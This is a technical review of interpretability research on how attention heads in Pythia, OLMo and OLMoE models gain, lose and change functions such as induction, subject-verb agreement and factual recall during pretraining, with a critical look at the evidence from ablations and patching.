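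Xu argues that a decaying head's importance depends on what the head becomes. A head that becomes an attention sink leaves the circuit, while one that becomes a duplicate-token head performs a different step in it. The group results alone could suggest that dense models replace their induction heads while mixture-of-experts models keep the old ones and add more. Xu rejects this reading, since L10·H2 and L6·H1 belong to the same model and only L6·H1 still matters.

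Xu also concludes that the screen misses part of what induction depends on. L3·H15 is the best evidence. Its induction selectivity never exceeds 1, so no induction screen would select it, but removing it causes a 3.2-point drop.

### How far the destination explains the difference

The contrast within OLMoE is a good reason to doubt that architecture alone determines what happens to a head. It's much weaker evidence for the rule that destination does, because it rests on one head of each kind. Xu never removed L7·H15, the strongest decaying head, by itself. Removing all three heads together lowers performance by 4.0 points, while removing only L6·H1 lowers it by 3.1 and removing only L10·H2 lowers it by 0.3. The remaining 0.6 points might be due to L7·H15, but the effects of separate ablations don't have to add up to the effect of a joint one.

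L6·H1 also had a much higher early selectivity than L10·H2 (156 versus 59). Without an ablation of L10·H2 alone at formation, we can't tell whether it ever mattered for induction. If it didn't, becoming a sink doesn't explain why it was irrelevant at the end.

A head can also attend heavily to the first token and still be useful for induction. L4·H4 is in the sink class but is still Pythia 1B's strongest induction head. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes a head in the smaller Pythia 410M, L11·H14, whose selectivity is 287 for the first token and 124 for B. Removing that head alone halves the model's induction accuracy. Pythia 1B's three retired heads differ from these heads because they no longer attend much to B, and labeling them as sinks adds little to that description.

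The finished models' low accuracy is also a problem because it leaves few correct answers for an ablation to remove. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports accuracies of 4.05% for Pythia, 1.00% for OLMo and 4.80% for OLMoE, or 81, 20 and 96 correct sequences out of 2,000. These rates are still about a hundred times better than guessing for OLMo and hundreds of times better for the other two. Xu reports no ablations of OLMo's late joiners.

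If removing three heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 10.2 points at formation, the model must have got at least 10.2% of the sequences right at that time. By the same reasoning, OLMoE must have got at least 10.3% right. Both models therefore lost more than half of their accuracy on this test by the end of training. Xu calls the induction ability "developmentally stable" without discussing this drop, which counts against describing the change as turnover, because turnover requires that the model keep the behaviour.

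The ability may have survived even though the test stopped showing it. Removing one random set of heads from the same layers as Pythia's induction heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* repeated this with eight more random sets and got accuracies from 0.65% to 28%, averaging 8%. So Pythia can apparently find B much more often than it predicts it, and something in the intact model seems to interfere with the answer. Three follow-up ablations didn't identify the cause.

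Results on ordinary text give some support to the idea that the induction ability survived. When *Spectral Probe-Circuits* removed OLMoE's final induction circuit on web text, accuracy at positions where induction should help fell 7.5 times as much as after a random removal. But Xu didn't run this test on the decaying heads, so Pythia's three decaying heads could still be active on ordinary text and dormant only on the random sequences.

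The random comparisons vary in strength too. In OLMoE, one draw of four random heads from the final circuit's layers produced a drop of 3.5 of the available 4.8 points. The 4.0-point drop for the three decaying heads doesn't look remarkable by comparison, though those heads sit in partly different layers. The preprint also doesn't report the size of the group's z-score. The single-head results for L6·H1 and L3·H15 are much more convincing.

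Even in OLMoE, random heads from the same layer are a fairly weak comparison. About three-quarters of the model's heads are attention sinks by the end of pretraining, so a randomly chosen head often does very little. Any active head could stand out against such heads, whether or not it had a specific role in induction. Active heads unrelated to induction would make a stricter comparison.

Each of the three models was trained only once. Xu accepts that different heads would probably decay in another run, and limits the claim to the two fates. But only OLMoE has heads that went from induction to duplicate-token attention, so nobody knows whether that fate depends on the architecture, the training data or chance.

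### Whether duplicate-token heads belong to the induction circuit

Xu explains why L6·H1 remains important by treating detecting the earlier A as one step of induction. On this view, the head once copied B and now finds the earlier A for other heads.

In the standard circuit, no other head has to find the earlier A for the induction head. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes induction heads as typically relying on a previous-token head. The one-layer models with modified keys illustrate the point well. Barez and colleagues note that the circuit could form within a single layer in these models, so a duplicate-token head would have no earlier layer in which to prepare anything for the induction head.

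OLMoE also uses the standard previous-token step. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing its eight previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%. The duplicate-token heads must therefore add something to the usual circuit or affect the prediction in some other way.

Heads that read from the earlier A can't be supplying B directly. A token's position can hold information only about that token and the ones before it, and B comes after the earlier A. These heads must therefore affect the prediction indirectly.

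Consistent with Xu's account, L6·H1 could strengthen the signal that the current token is A by copying A's identity from its earlier position to the last one. Later induction heads build their queries from that signal, so they might match the "preceded by A" mark more reliably. A head can help only heads in later layers, so L6·H1 could help L7·H0, L9·H8 and L12·H14, but not L5·H10. L7·H15 could help only L9·H8 and L12·H14, while L3·H15 could help all four.

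Alternatively, the head might affect accuracy without acting through the induction heads. Accuracy depends on whether B is more likely than every other token, so a head can raise it by making a competing token less likely. For example, a head that detects a repeated token could lower the probability that the model repeats A again. Removing such a head would lower accuracy even if the induction heads still attended to B exactly as before.

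The ablations don't distinguish between these two explanations. Removing L6·H1 alone lowers the score by 3.1 points, and removing L3·H15 alone lowers it by 3.2. Together these drops exceed the total of 4.8, so at least 30 of the 96 correct answers must depend on both heads. We'd expect this overlap if the two heads fed the same induction heads, but also if B only just wins in most of those sequences, so that many kinds of disturbance would change the result.

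*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) applied the same screening and ablation method to four more complex tasks in these three models, with ten random draws for each comparison. The method worked in all of them, but it identified different circuits in different models. If the same task can depend on different attention patterns in different models, duplicate-token attention in L6·H1 doesn't by itself show which step the head performs.

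OLMoE still needs L6·H1, a decaying head, for induction on these sequences, but how the head helps is unknown. A researcher could find out by removing L6·H1's contribution only from the queries of L7·H0, L9·H8 and L12·H14. If those heads then attended less to B and accuracy fell by about 3 points, Xu would be right that L6·H1 moved within the circuit. If accuracy fell only when the contribution was removed from the final prediction, the head would be helping from outside the circuit. The second version of the preprint does not include this test.

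## Changing heads behind grammar and factual recall

Grammar is a better test of turnover than induction on random tokens, because the finished models fail the induction test most of the time. Pythia models learn to match verbs to their subjects within the first few billion tokens and can still do it at the end of training, but in seven of eleven runs, a different head was mainly responsible for this by then. Heads involved in factual recall in OLMo-7B seem to change even more often, but the evidence for that is weaker.

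### Stable steps in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues claimed in 2024 that the heads that carry out an algorithm can change during pretraining while the algorithm stays the same. They studied four tasks. One used the sentences about John and Mary, and the others tested whether models continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, refer to Paul as "he", and follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The team measured performance in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion, at all 154 checkpoints.

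Their search treats the model as a graph, in which an edge connects the output of one component to the input of a later one. For each edge, they estimated how much performance would change if the edge carried its activation from a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with the names' roles swapped. Testing each edge directly would take a separate run, so they used gradients, which score all the edges in a fixed number of runs. They then looked for the smallest set of top-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every other edge carried its activation from the corrupted input.

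The resulting circuits kept gaining and losing components throughout training, although their overlap with the final circuit rose over time. Components fluctuated most in the two smallest models, and the pronoun circuits changed considerably even late in training. These figures count feed-forward networks as well as heads, so they don't measure turnover among heads alone. The number of components needed to reach 80% also rose and fell, with no clear pattern across models or tasks.

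Tigges and colleagues followed individual heads in Pythia 160M. L4·H6 began to work as a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. L5·H9 was the model's main successor head, a type that promotes the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". It lost this function near the end of training, just as L11·H0 became better at it.

These scores come from the heads' weights. To score a name-mover head, the researchers took the model's early representation of a name, passed it through the head's output-value weights, and checked whether the name was among the top five predicted tokens. This simulates a head that attends only to the name. A falling score therefore means that the head copies something different, regardless of where it attends.

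The claim that the algorithm stayed the same is broader than its evidence, which comes only from the John-and-Mary task in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues tested every checkpoint after the circuit formed in Pythia 160M and about a third of the checkpoints in larger models. Name-mover heads and heads that suppress the repeated name together consistently accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer. The circuits in the larger models used duplicate-token heads, but the one in Pythia 160M did not, so the algorithm varied somewhat with size. Tigges and colleagues warn that results might differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

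### Scoring the heads that carry a subject's number

Tigges and colleagues describe subject-verb agreement as a task for which feed-forward networks do most of the computation. At least one attention head is still needed when other words separate the subject from the verb, because only attention moves information between tokens. Yao and colleagues searched for heads involved in agreement in Pythia 1B and in ten runs of Pythia 410M that began from different random weights.

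The main test uses openings like "The guard near the doctors", which the model should continue with "is", "was" or "has". Each opening is paired with one that differs only in the subject's number, such as "The guards near the doctors". A model passes a pair only if it prefers the right verb for both openings. At step 512 the models still favoured singular verbs whatever the subject, and none passed more than 2% of the pairs. By step 2,000, or about 4.2 billion tokens, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%. At the end of training their median accuracy was 91.7%, and the average strength of their preference for the right verb was almost unchanged.

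To score a head, the researchers combine two interventions at the position where the model predicts the verb. The first gives the necessity score defined earlier. The second is activation patching. They insert the head's output from the twin sentence and compute

sufficiency = (G − G after patching) / (G − G of the twin)

G is the model's average preference for the original sentence's verb. "G of the twin" is the preference for that same verb when the model is given the twin sentence, and it is negative if the model has learned agreement. A sufficiency of 1 means that patching the head changes the prediction as much as changing the subject does.

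L13·H7 in the finished Pythia 1B is an example. The model's preference is 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on their twins. Replacing the head's output with its average lowers the preference to 1.15, so necessity is (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48, or 67%. Inserting the head's output from the twin lowers it to −1.25, which means the model now prefers the wrong verb on average. Sufficiency is therefore (3.48 + 1.25) / 6.96, or 68%.

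Yao and colleagues rank heads by the lower of the two scores, so a head ranks high only if both scores are high. A head with a good backup can rank low.

### From L15·H7 to L13·H7

The table gives this lower score for the three most important heads in Pythia 1B, as a percentage.

| Training step | Tokens (billions) | L15·H7 | L15·H2 | L13·H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 42.5 | 48.4 | at most 1.7 |
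| 2,000 | 4.2 | 49.4 | 30.7 | at most 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 16.8 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 37.7 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 105 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

L13·H7 took over gradually. It was already contributing when L15·H7 peaked, and it became the leading head by step 18,000. From step 2,000 on, the three scores add up to between 77% and 87% at every checkpoint. The effects of separate interventions need not have a meaningful sum, but such a steady total suggests that a single function moved between the heads. Most of this shift happened after the model had learned agreement.

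L13·H7 does the job somewhat differently from L15·H7. L15·H7 is in the last of Pythia 1B's layers, which are numbered 0 to 15. Hakimi and colleagues mention that Pythia computes attention and feed-forward outputs in parallel within each layer, so no feed-forward network can process what L15·H7 writes. Two more layers can process the output of L13·H7. In the finished model, Yao and colleagues found eight feed-forward neurons in those layers that respond to the subject's number and promote or suppress particular verb forms.

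The heads also differ in where they get the subject's number from. L15·H7 takes it almost entirely from the subject itself. L13·H7 did too at step 5,000, when its effect through the preposition "near" was only about 5% as large as its effect through the subject. By the end of training, the effect through "near" was almost half as large as the effect through the subject. Some earlier head must have copied the number to "near", but the scan doesn't identify it because it covered heads only at the position of the prediction.

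The earlier and later circuits both represent the subject's number, carry it to the end of the phrase, and choose a verb. The later circuit also collects the number at the preposition and processes it further after L13·H7. Whether a model has kept its algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

### Neurons that changed their route

Yao and colleagues also measured how many neurons the circuit needs at the subject. They ranked feed-forward neurons by a gradient-based estimate of how much each supports the right verb, then looked for the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that together reached 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. They tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, so the counts are approximate.

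Of Pythia 1B's roughly 131,000 feed-forward neurons, the circuit needed 555 at step 2,000, 83 at step 5,000 and 21 at step 18,000. The number then rose to 41 by step 50,000 and ended at 31. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the 42 needed at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set.

These neurons stayed while the leading head changed, and Yao and colleagues describe them as switching from one head to the other. A neuron writes to the residual stream, not to a particular head, so the researchers had to test which head carried its effect. They gave the neuron its activation from the twin sentence and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated this while holding fixed what one head copied from the neuron's position. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. For example, if changing a neuron has an effect of 10% and this falls to 4% when L13·H7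 is held fixed, then 6 of the 10 points went through L13·H7.

For neurons at the verb position, the researchers reversed the test by patching a head, restoring the neuron to its original activation, and measuring how much of the head's effect disappeared.

They applied these tests to the 32 highest-ranked neurons across three positions (subject, preposition and prediction) at each checkpoint. Early in training, most of the neurons they could assign to a route worked with L15·H7. Around the middle of the transition, many worked with both heads, and by the end most worked with L13·H7.

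The simplest reading is that L13·H7 learned to use a signal already in the residual stream, so the model didn't have to build a second circuit from scratch. This would also explain why a neuron can change its route and still respond to plurals. Yao and colleagues hypothesise that the broad early circuit serves as a scaffold for the smaller one, but don't test this.

The final circuit, reduced by hand, consists of 18 neurons and L13·H7, with a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. It also works on relative clauses and on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, where it scores 73% and 82%. It works much less well when an adverb precedes the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", where sufficiency falls to 42%. Other components must carry more of the number signal in those sentences. Since most of the tests use one type of sentence, heads that seem to have dropped out may still contribute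 in others.

### Ten runs of Pythia 410M

What happened in Pythia 1B could be specific to one run. Across the ten runs of Pythia 410M, the leading head often changed, but not always. The percentages in the next table are again the lower of necessity and sufficiency.

| Run | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, step 143,000 | Subject neurons at steps 2,000 / 50,000 / 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
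| 0 | L22·H11 (69.9%) | L22·H11 (65.2%) | 766 / 14 / 12 |
| 1 | L19·H15 (89.9%) | L19·H15 (80.7%) | 462 / 12 / 6 |
| 2 | L23·H10 (49.4%) | L21·H9 (33.9%) | 345 / 23 / 48 |
| 3 | L23·H11 (55.6%) | L23·H0 (52.5%) | 491 / 12 / 30 |
| 4 | L17·H8 (93.7%) | L22·H6 (71.3%) | 446 / 35 / 255 |
| 5 | L20·H15 (80.4%) | L20·H15 (87.6%) | 477 / 58 / 29 |
| 6 | L21·H6 (42.1%) | L22·H4 (56.2%) | 569 / 9 / 8 |
| 7 | L17·H3 (68.6%) | L17·H3 (50.9%) | 473 / 16 / 14 |
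| 8 | L22·H7 (85.0%) | L16·H13 (48.6%) | 467 / 15 / 14 |
| 9 | L23·H1 (58.6%) | L16·H14 (32.4%) | 472 / 36 / 58 |

The leading head changed in six runs. The lead moved to an earlier layer in three of them, as in Pythia 1B, and to a later layer in two. In run 3, the old and new leaders were both in the last layer. A head can lose even a strong early lead, as L17·H8 did in run 4 after having the highest score of all at step 2,000.

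Yao and colleagues also report that none of the eleven models had the same top three heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. Changes in the top-ranked head are better evidence, because lower-ranked heads can score so low that a tiny change reorders the list. In Pythia 1B, the third-ranked head scores only 7.2% at the first checkpoint and 6.4% at the second.

The circuits shrank in every run, though not steadily, from a median of about 470 subject neurons at step 2,000 to about 20 at the end. The number of neurons rebounded sharply at about step 83,000 in run 3 and step 123,000 in run 4, when each run had a loss spike, a sudden increase in the model's prediction error.

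In run 3, the model kept its ability to choose the right verb, but none of the 12 neurons that the circuit needed at step 50,000 was in the final set. In run 4, the model lost much of this ability and had to relearn it, so part of the change was forgetting. Only one of the 35 neurons that its circuit needed at step 50,000 was in the final set of 255. The timing links the spikes to the reorganisation, but it doesn't show whether the spikes caused it or whether something else caused both.

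Loss spikes can't explain every change of head, because four of the eight runs without spikes still ended with a different leading head. The circuits in runs 2 and 9 also grew late in training, though much less than the circuit in run 4.

### Role changes in OLMo-7B

The evidence from factual recall is broader but less direct. Hakimi and colleagues used 160 facts from ten relations to trace how OLMo-7B's 1,024 heads contribute to sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They studied 40 checkpoints, spaced about 21 billion tokens apart from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens, and the final model at 2,731 billion.

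The researchers kept only facts for which the final model gave the correct first token a probability above 75%, so their measure of turnover leaves out facts the model learned and then forgot. The model's accuracy reached 80% by 104 billion tokens on places and similar answers, but only at about 293 billion on people's names. Before then, changes among the heads that recall names may be part of learning the names.

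To trace a prediction, Hakimi and colleagues start at the predicted token and work backwards through the model. At each step they keep only the connections that contribute more than a set amount, and the heads that remain are on the route to that token. They then give each head the first role on this list that fits:

- **General:** the head is on the route for more than 10% of all tokens, on average across the facts.
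- **Entity:** it is on the route for more than 10% of the tokens in subjects and answers.
- **Relation-answer:** it is on the route for more than 10% of the answer tokens within a single relation, such as countries and their capitals.
- **Answer-specific:** it is on the route for more than 10% of the answer tokens of a single fact.
- **Deactivated:** none of these applies.

If an answer has fewer than ten tokens, a head counts as answer-specific even if it is on the route for only one of them.

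The next table gives the probability that a head with the role on the left has each role at the following checkpoint. The last column is calculated from these probabilities.

| Current role | General | Entity | Relation-answer | Answer-specific | Deactivated | Expected stay (checkpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20 |
| Entity | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.8 |
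| Relation-answer | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Answer-specific | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| Deactivated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 25 |

The calculation makes the Markov assumption, which is that a head's next role depends only on its current one. If a head keeps its role with probability p, the probability that it stays for exactly n checkpoints is pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p), and the average stay is

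expected stay = 1 / (1 − p)

The expected stay is 1/0.05, or 20 checkpoints (about 420 billion tokens), for a general head and 1/0.52, or 1.9 checkpoints (about 40 billion tokens), for an answer-specific head. The longer stays are sensitive to rounding. If the true probability that a general head stays general were between 0.945 and 0.955, its expected stay would be between 18 and 22 checkpoints.

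An answer-specific head can lose that role by becoming a relation-answer head, which contributes to more answers than before, or by becoming deactivated. The first happens with probability 0.21 and the second with probability 0.29.

As another sign of high turnover, Hakimi and colleagues cite an overlap of only 0.2 between the answer-specific heads in the final model and those at "the checkpoint just before". But that checkpoint is at 838 billion tokens and the final model is at 2,731 billion, a gap about 90 times the usual interval.

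An overlap of 0.2 is surprisingly high for such a long gap. If the two sets are about the same size, a third of the heads in each set are also in the other. Multiplying the transition matrix by itself gives a much faster decline: only about 26% of answer-specific heads would have that role two checkpoints later, 16% after three and 10% after five.

The published counts of role changes suggest even more continuity. Of the 99 answer-specific heads in the final model, 51 had a different role at 838 billion tokens, which leaves 48 with the same role. Another 44 heads were answer-specific at 838 billion tokens but not in the final model. The overlap would then be 48 / (48 + 44 + 51), or about 0.34. The article doesn't explain why this differs from 0.2.

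On either figure, the Markov assumption fails over long stretches of training. Roles may have changed more slowly after 838 billion tokens, or many heads may repeatedly cross the 10% threshold and regain roles they have just lost. The expected stay therefore estimates how soon a head's label will change, but gives little information about how long the head remains useful.

Part of the change also comes from growth in the number of heads with any role, which rose from 113 at the first checkpoint to 423 in the final model. Over the same period, general heads increased from 94 to 233 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. Heads in layers 10 to 18 changed roles less often than those in earlier and later layers.

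All these roles are attributions that no ablation tested. Tracing has one advantage over ablation, which is that it leaves the model intact, so other heads can't compensate and hide a contribution. But a head may add a lot to the residual stream without affecting which answer the model gives.

### What the studies establish about individual heads

How researchers select heads also affects which changes they can detect. *Start Making Sense(s)* looked for heads in Pythia that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". It selected heads whose attention to the settling word rose as the model got better at telling meanings apart. In Pythia 14M, two heads in layer 3 matched this pattern well, and removing the selected heads harmed performance. But a head that did this work early and then stopped would match poorly, because its attention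 would fall while the model's performance did not. The method favours persistent heads, so the heads it finds aren't evidence against turnover.

L4·H6 in Pythia 160M stopped copying names, but Tigges and colleagues don't report how much the model depended on it before and after, or whether it took up another function. The OLMo-7B results show how often roles change across many heads, but they can't show what happened to any one head.

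Pythia 1B is the best documented case because Yao and colleagues intervened on the same heads throughout training. L13·H7 joined late and became the main channel for the subject's number. L15·H2 still carried the number, but more weakly, and its score fell from 48.4% to 14.2%.

L15·H7 comes close to retiring from agreement. Its final score is 3.9%, only slightly above the 2.7% of the fifth-ranked head, L13·H4. But the article doesn't report how L15·H7 compares with random heads from layer 15, which would settle whether it has retired. It also doesn't show whether L15·H7 stopped attending to the subject or kept attending to it but stopped copying its number.

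L15·H7's later function has not been established. It may have taken on another function or become an attention sink. It could also be a backup that matters only when L13·H7 fails, or it might still carry the subject's number in sentences with an adverb before the verb, where the final circuit works less well. Repeating the interventions on those sentences, first with L13·H7 intact and then with it removed, would test the last two possibilities.

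## Why heads change function

L15·H7 in Pythia 1B lost most of its role in subject-verb agreement while the model kept choosing the right verbs. Yao and colleagues saw the leading head change in most of their runs and say they have no explanation. Research on other behaviours suggests three possible explanations. A later mechanism may develop out of an earlier one and reuse its heads, two strategies may need the same heads to do different things, or heads may lose their functions as they turn into attention sinks.

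### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Evidence for reuse comes from function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the output of such a head roughly encodes "give the capital". If researchers add the combined output of these heads to a run whose prompt lacks useful examples, most models can still do the task.

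Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens r₁ … r₅₀ and measured how much each token in the second copy attends to the token that came next in the first copy:

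induction score = average over i of attention(second rᵢ → first rᵢ₊₁)

The function-vector score uses activation patching. For each task, they averaged the head's output over prompts with ten correct examples. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average output:

function-vector score = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, inserted output) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

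The induction score describes only where a head attends, while the function-vector score measures an effect on the model's answer.

Few heads rank in the top 2% on both induction and function-vector scores. Seven of the 12 models have no such head, and in the others the overlap is 5–15%. But the two scores are related. In most models, the top function-vector heads have higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and the top induction heads rank similarly high on function-vector scores.

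This correlation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks fell more than after random removals, but some of those heads were also function-vector heads. They therefore repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model, Pythia 70M.

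Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads at eight checkpoints in each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 (2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads at about step 16,000 (34 billion). Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose.

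They found no head that changed in the opposite direction, from function-vector head to induction head, but this evidence is weakened by the timing, which made such a change unlikely. Hardly any function-vector heads existed before step 16,000, long after the induction heads had formed. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* tracks both the induction and function-vector scores in newer models with up to 3 billion parameters, but its regular checkpoints are too far apart to capture the first appearance of induction heads.

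These heads fit the definition of repurposed heads better than any in the earlier studies, because the evidence for their new function is causal. But the function-vector score depends on the whole model as well as the head. A model that can barely do the tasks at step 1,000 won't give the right answer whatever output one inserts. A head's score could therefore rise because later layers have learned to use an output that the head produced all along. The evidence that these heads lose induction comes only from their attention patterns.

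Yin and Steinhardt consider two interpretations and favour the one in which induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism. An induction head already finds relevant earlier positions and copies information from them, so training might need to change only what it copies. On this view, the head loses the old mechanism when the new one proves more useful. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

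Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs. As a head's attention spreads over more kinds of pattern, its induction score falls even though it can still do induction. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still does a lot of harm, which would be odd if the mechanism needed both. I don't think the objection is decisive, because their test excluded only the top 2% by induction score. The group they removed still included heads at the 90th or 95th percentile, which may well do some induction.

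### Whether induction has to come first

Even if many function-vector heads start as induction heads, they might have formed without that stage. Ablating a finished model can't test this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it shows only what the model depends on at that checkpoint. To find out, researchers have to intervene while the heads are forming.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, used a training method called HAPAX, under which learning induction does little to reduce the loss. If "Ada Lovelace" occurs twice in a passage, the model still reads the second "Lovelace", but its error in predicting that token doesn't count towards the loss. The same applies to every token that completes a pair seen earlier in the passage. Şahin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way on 41.7 billion tokens, with Pythia's settings, and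 excluded about 32% of the tokens from the loss.

At step 5,000, this model correctly continued 13.3% of repeated random sequences, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so the drop in copying came from which tokens the researchers excluded rather than how many.

The HAPAX model nevertheless learned tasks whose answers it couldn't copy, such as naming capitals or forming the past tense. Its average accuracy on 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some of the normal model's score came from repeating answers from the prompt. When none of the examples had the same answer as the test question, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. Both models began to improve at about the same time. Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and its performance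 on the tasks depended on them.

This is strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't have to wait for many strong induction heads to form, though induction could still make a smaller contribution. In the HAPAX model, one head still put more than 80% of its attention on the induction target, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model, and the model's copying accuracy was down by 66% at the end of training. A stricter version also excluded near-repeats and cut copying by 89%. It averaged 12.8% on the harder form of the test, below the normal model, but it ignored more than half of all tokens, which could have harmed learning in other ways. The runs also stopped at step 19,900, soon after function-vector heads appear in Pythia.

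Another of their experiments suggests why the same head might do both jobs without one helping the other. They inserted into an untrained model the output of layer 4 from step 5,000 of the normal model, which carries information about previous tokens. The highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three top heads were also among the five strongest at the end of normal training. So some heads lean towards induction from the start because of their random initial weights. Such a head might learn induction first because induction is easy, and learn to encode tasks later for unrelated reasons.

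A full-length training run without copying would provide strong evidence against the induction-first version of reuse if heads that had never done induction became just as strong as function-vector heads. The weaker claim that training often reuses induction heads when they are available could still be true.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the early agreement circuit is a scaffold for the later one, which also involves reuse. They suppose that the early circuit forms partly by chance, from features that happen to help choose a verb. They compare the change to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later replaces this solution with a more general one. In their account, a new head takes over an existing function, whereas Yin and Steinhardt describe a head that changes its function.

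In the median run of Pythia 410M, 85% of the neurons in the smallest circuit belonged to the circuit at every checkpoint tested after step 8,000. But neurons that detect plural subjects would be useful to any head that carries grammatical number, so they might remain whether or not the early circuit helped the later one form. To test whether it helped, one could disable L15·H7 and L15·H2 from the start of training. If L13·H7 still became important just as early, it didn't need those heads to develop.

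### Competition between two strategies

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a transformer that learns one strategy and then replaces it. The model has two layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward networks. Each training sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third image that the model has to label. One of the first two images always shows the same character as the third, and each character keeps the same label throughout training.

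The model can solve this task in two ways:

- **Copying:** it finds the matching image in the sequence and copies the label that follows it. This is induction.
- **Remembered labels:** it has stored in its weights which label belongs to the character, so it looks for that label in the sequence and copies it. Which image the label follows makes no difference.

Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the test sequences to tell the strategies apart. After the swap, a model that copies gives the swapped label, while one that remembers gives the label from training. Copying dominated early in training. The strategies coexisted between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and remembering dominated after that.

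Both strategies use the heads in layer 2 to attend to a label and copy it, but they use the heads in layer 1 differently. In the copying strategy, the layer 1 heads act as previous-token heads and mark each label with the image before it, while in the strategy that uses remembered labels, they attend from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues believe that the heads then turn the label into something like a typical image of its character, but couldn't check this directly. The strategies compete for the heads in layer 1 because a head that puts most of its attention on the previous position can't also put most of it on the current one.

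Swapping weights between checkpoints confirmed this division. When the researchers replaced layer 2 in each earlier checkpoint with its final version, the checkpoint's behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start of training. When they held the embeddings and layer 1 fixed from a given checkpoint onwards, the model's strategy stopped changing at that point, even though layer 2 kept its later weights.

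On sequences with swapped labels, the heads in layer 2 first attend to the label after the matching image and later to the other label. An induction screen would count them as decaying heads, even though the change came from layer 1. Similarly, when L7·H15 in the language model OLMoE stops attending to B, the cause could be a change in the output of earlier layers. Xu's screen can't distinguish this from a change in the head's own weights.

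The strategies also help each other. Singh and colleagues trained a new model on sequences with random labels, which only copying can solve, and it learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they used layer 2 from the end of the original run. That layer might have kept traces of the earlier copying phase, so they repeated the test with layer 2 from a model trained on data that could be solved only by remembering labels. Copying developed only with weights from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that model's training.

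They also tested whether the model has to learn copying before it can learn to use remembered labels. When they prevented heads in layer 1 from attending to the previous position, copying couldn't form, but the model still learned to use remembered labels. If anything, the later strategy helped copying, because as it slowly formed, it supplied a layer 2 that copying could use.

Singh and colleagues summarise the interaction in a small mathematical model with four vectors. Vector a stands for the part that only copying uses, d for the part that only remembered labels use, and b and c for the shared parts. Stars mark the ideal values, and ⊗ is the tensor product:

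copying error C = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

remembering error R = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

loss = (C + μ) · R + α‖a⊗d‖²

Because the errors are multiplied, reducing either one lowers the loss. But if μ is above zero, perfect copying still leaves a loss of μR, while perfect remembering brings the product to zero. The last term penalises having both a and d at once. In the simulations, d has 160 entries and a has 20, so d is slower to learn. The model learns a first, then a shrinks back to zero as d grows.

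If μ is zero, the faster strategy takes over and persists. This suggested an experiment on the real transformer. The matching image in the original data was usually a different drawing of the same character, which made copying harder. When the researchers used the identical drawing instead, copying persisted. It also persisted after the same change in a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward networks, although copying had not fully faded in the comparison run when that run ended. Changing how useful the early strategy was therefore determined whether the heads kept their function. This is better causal evidence than any of the language-model studies provide.

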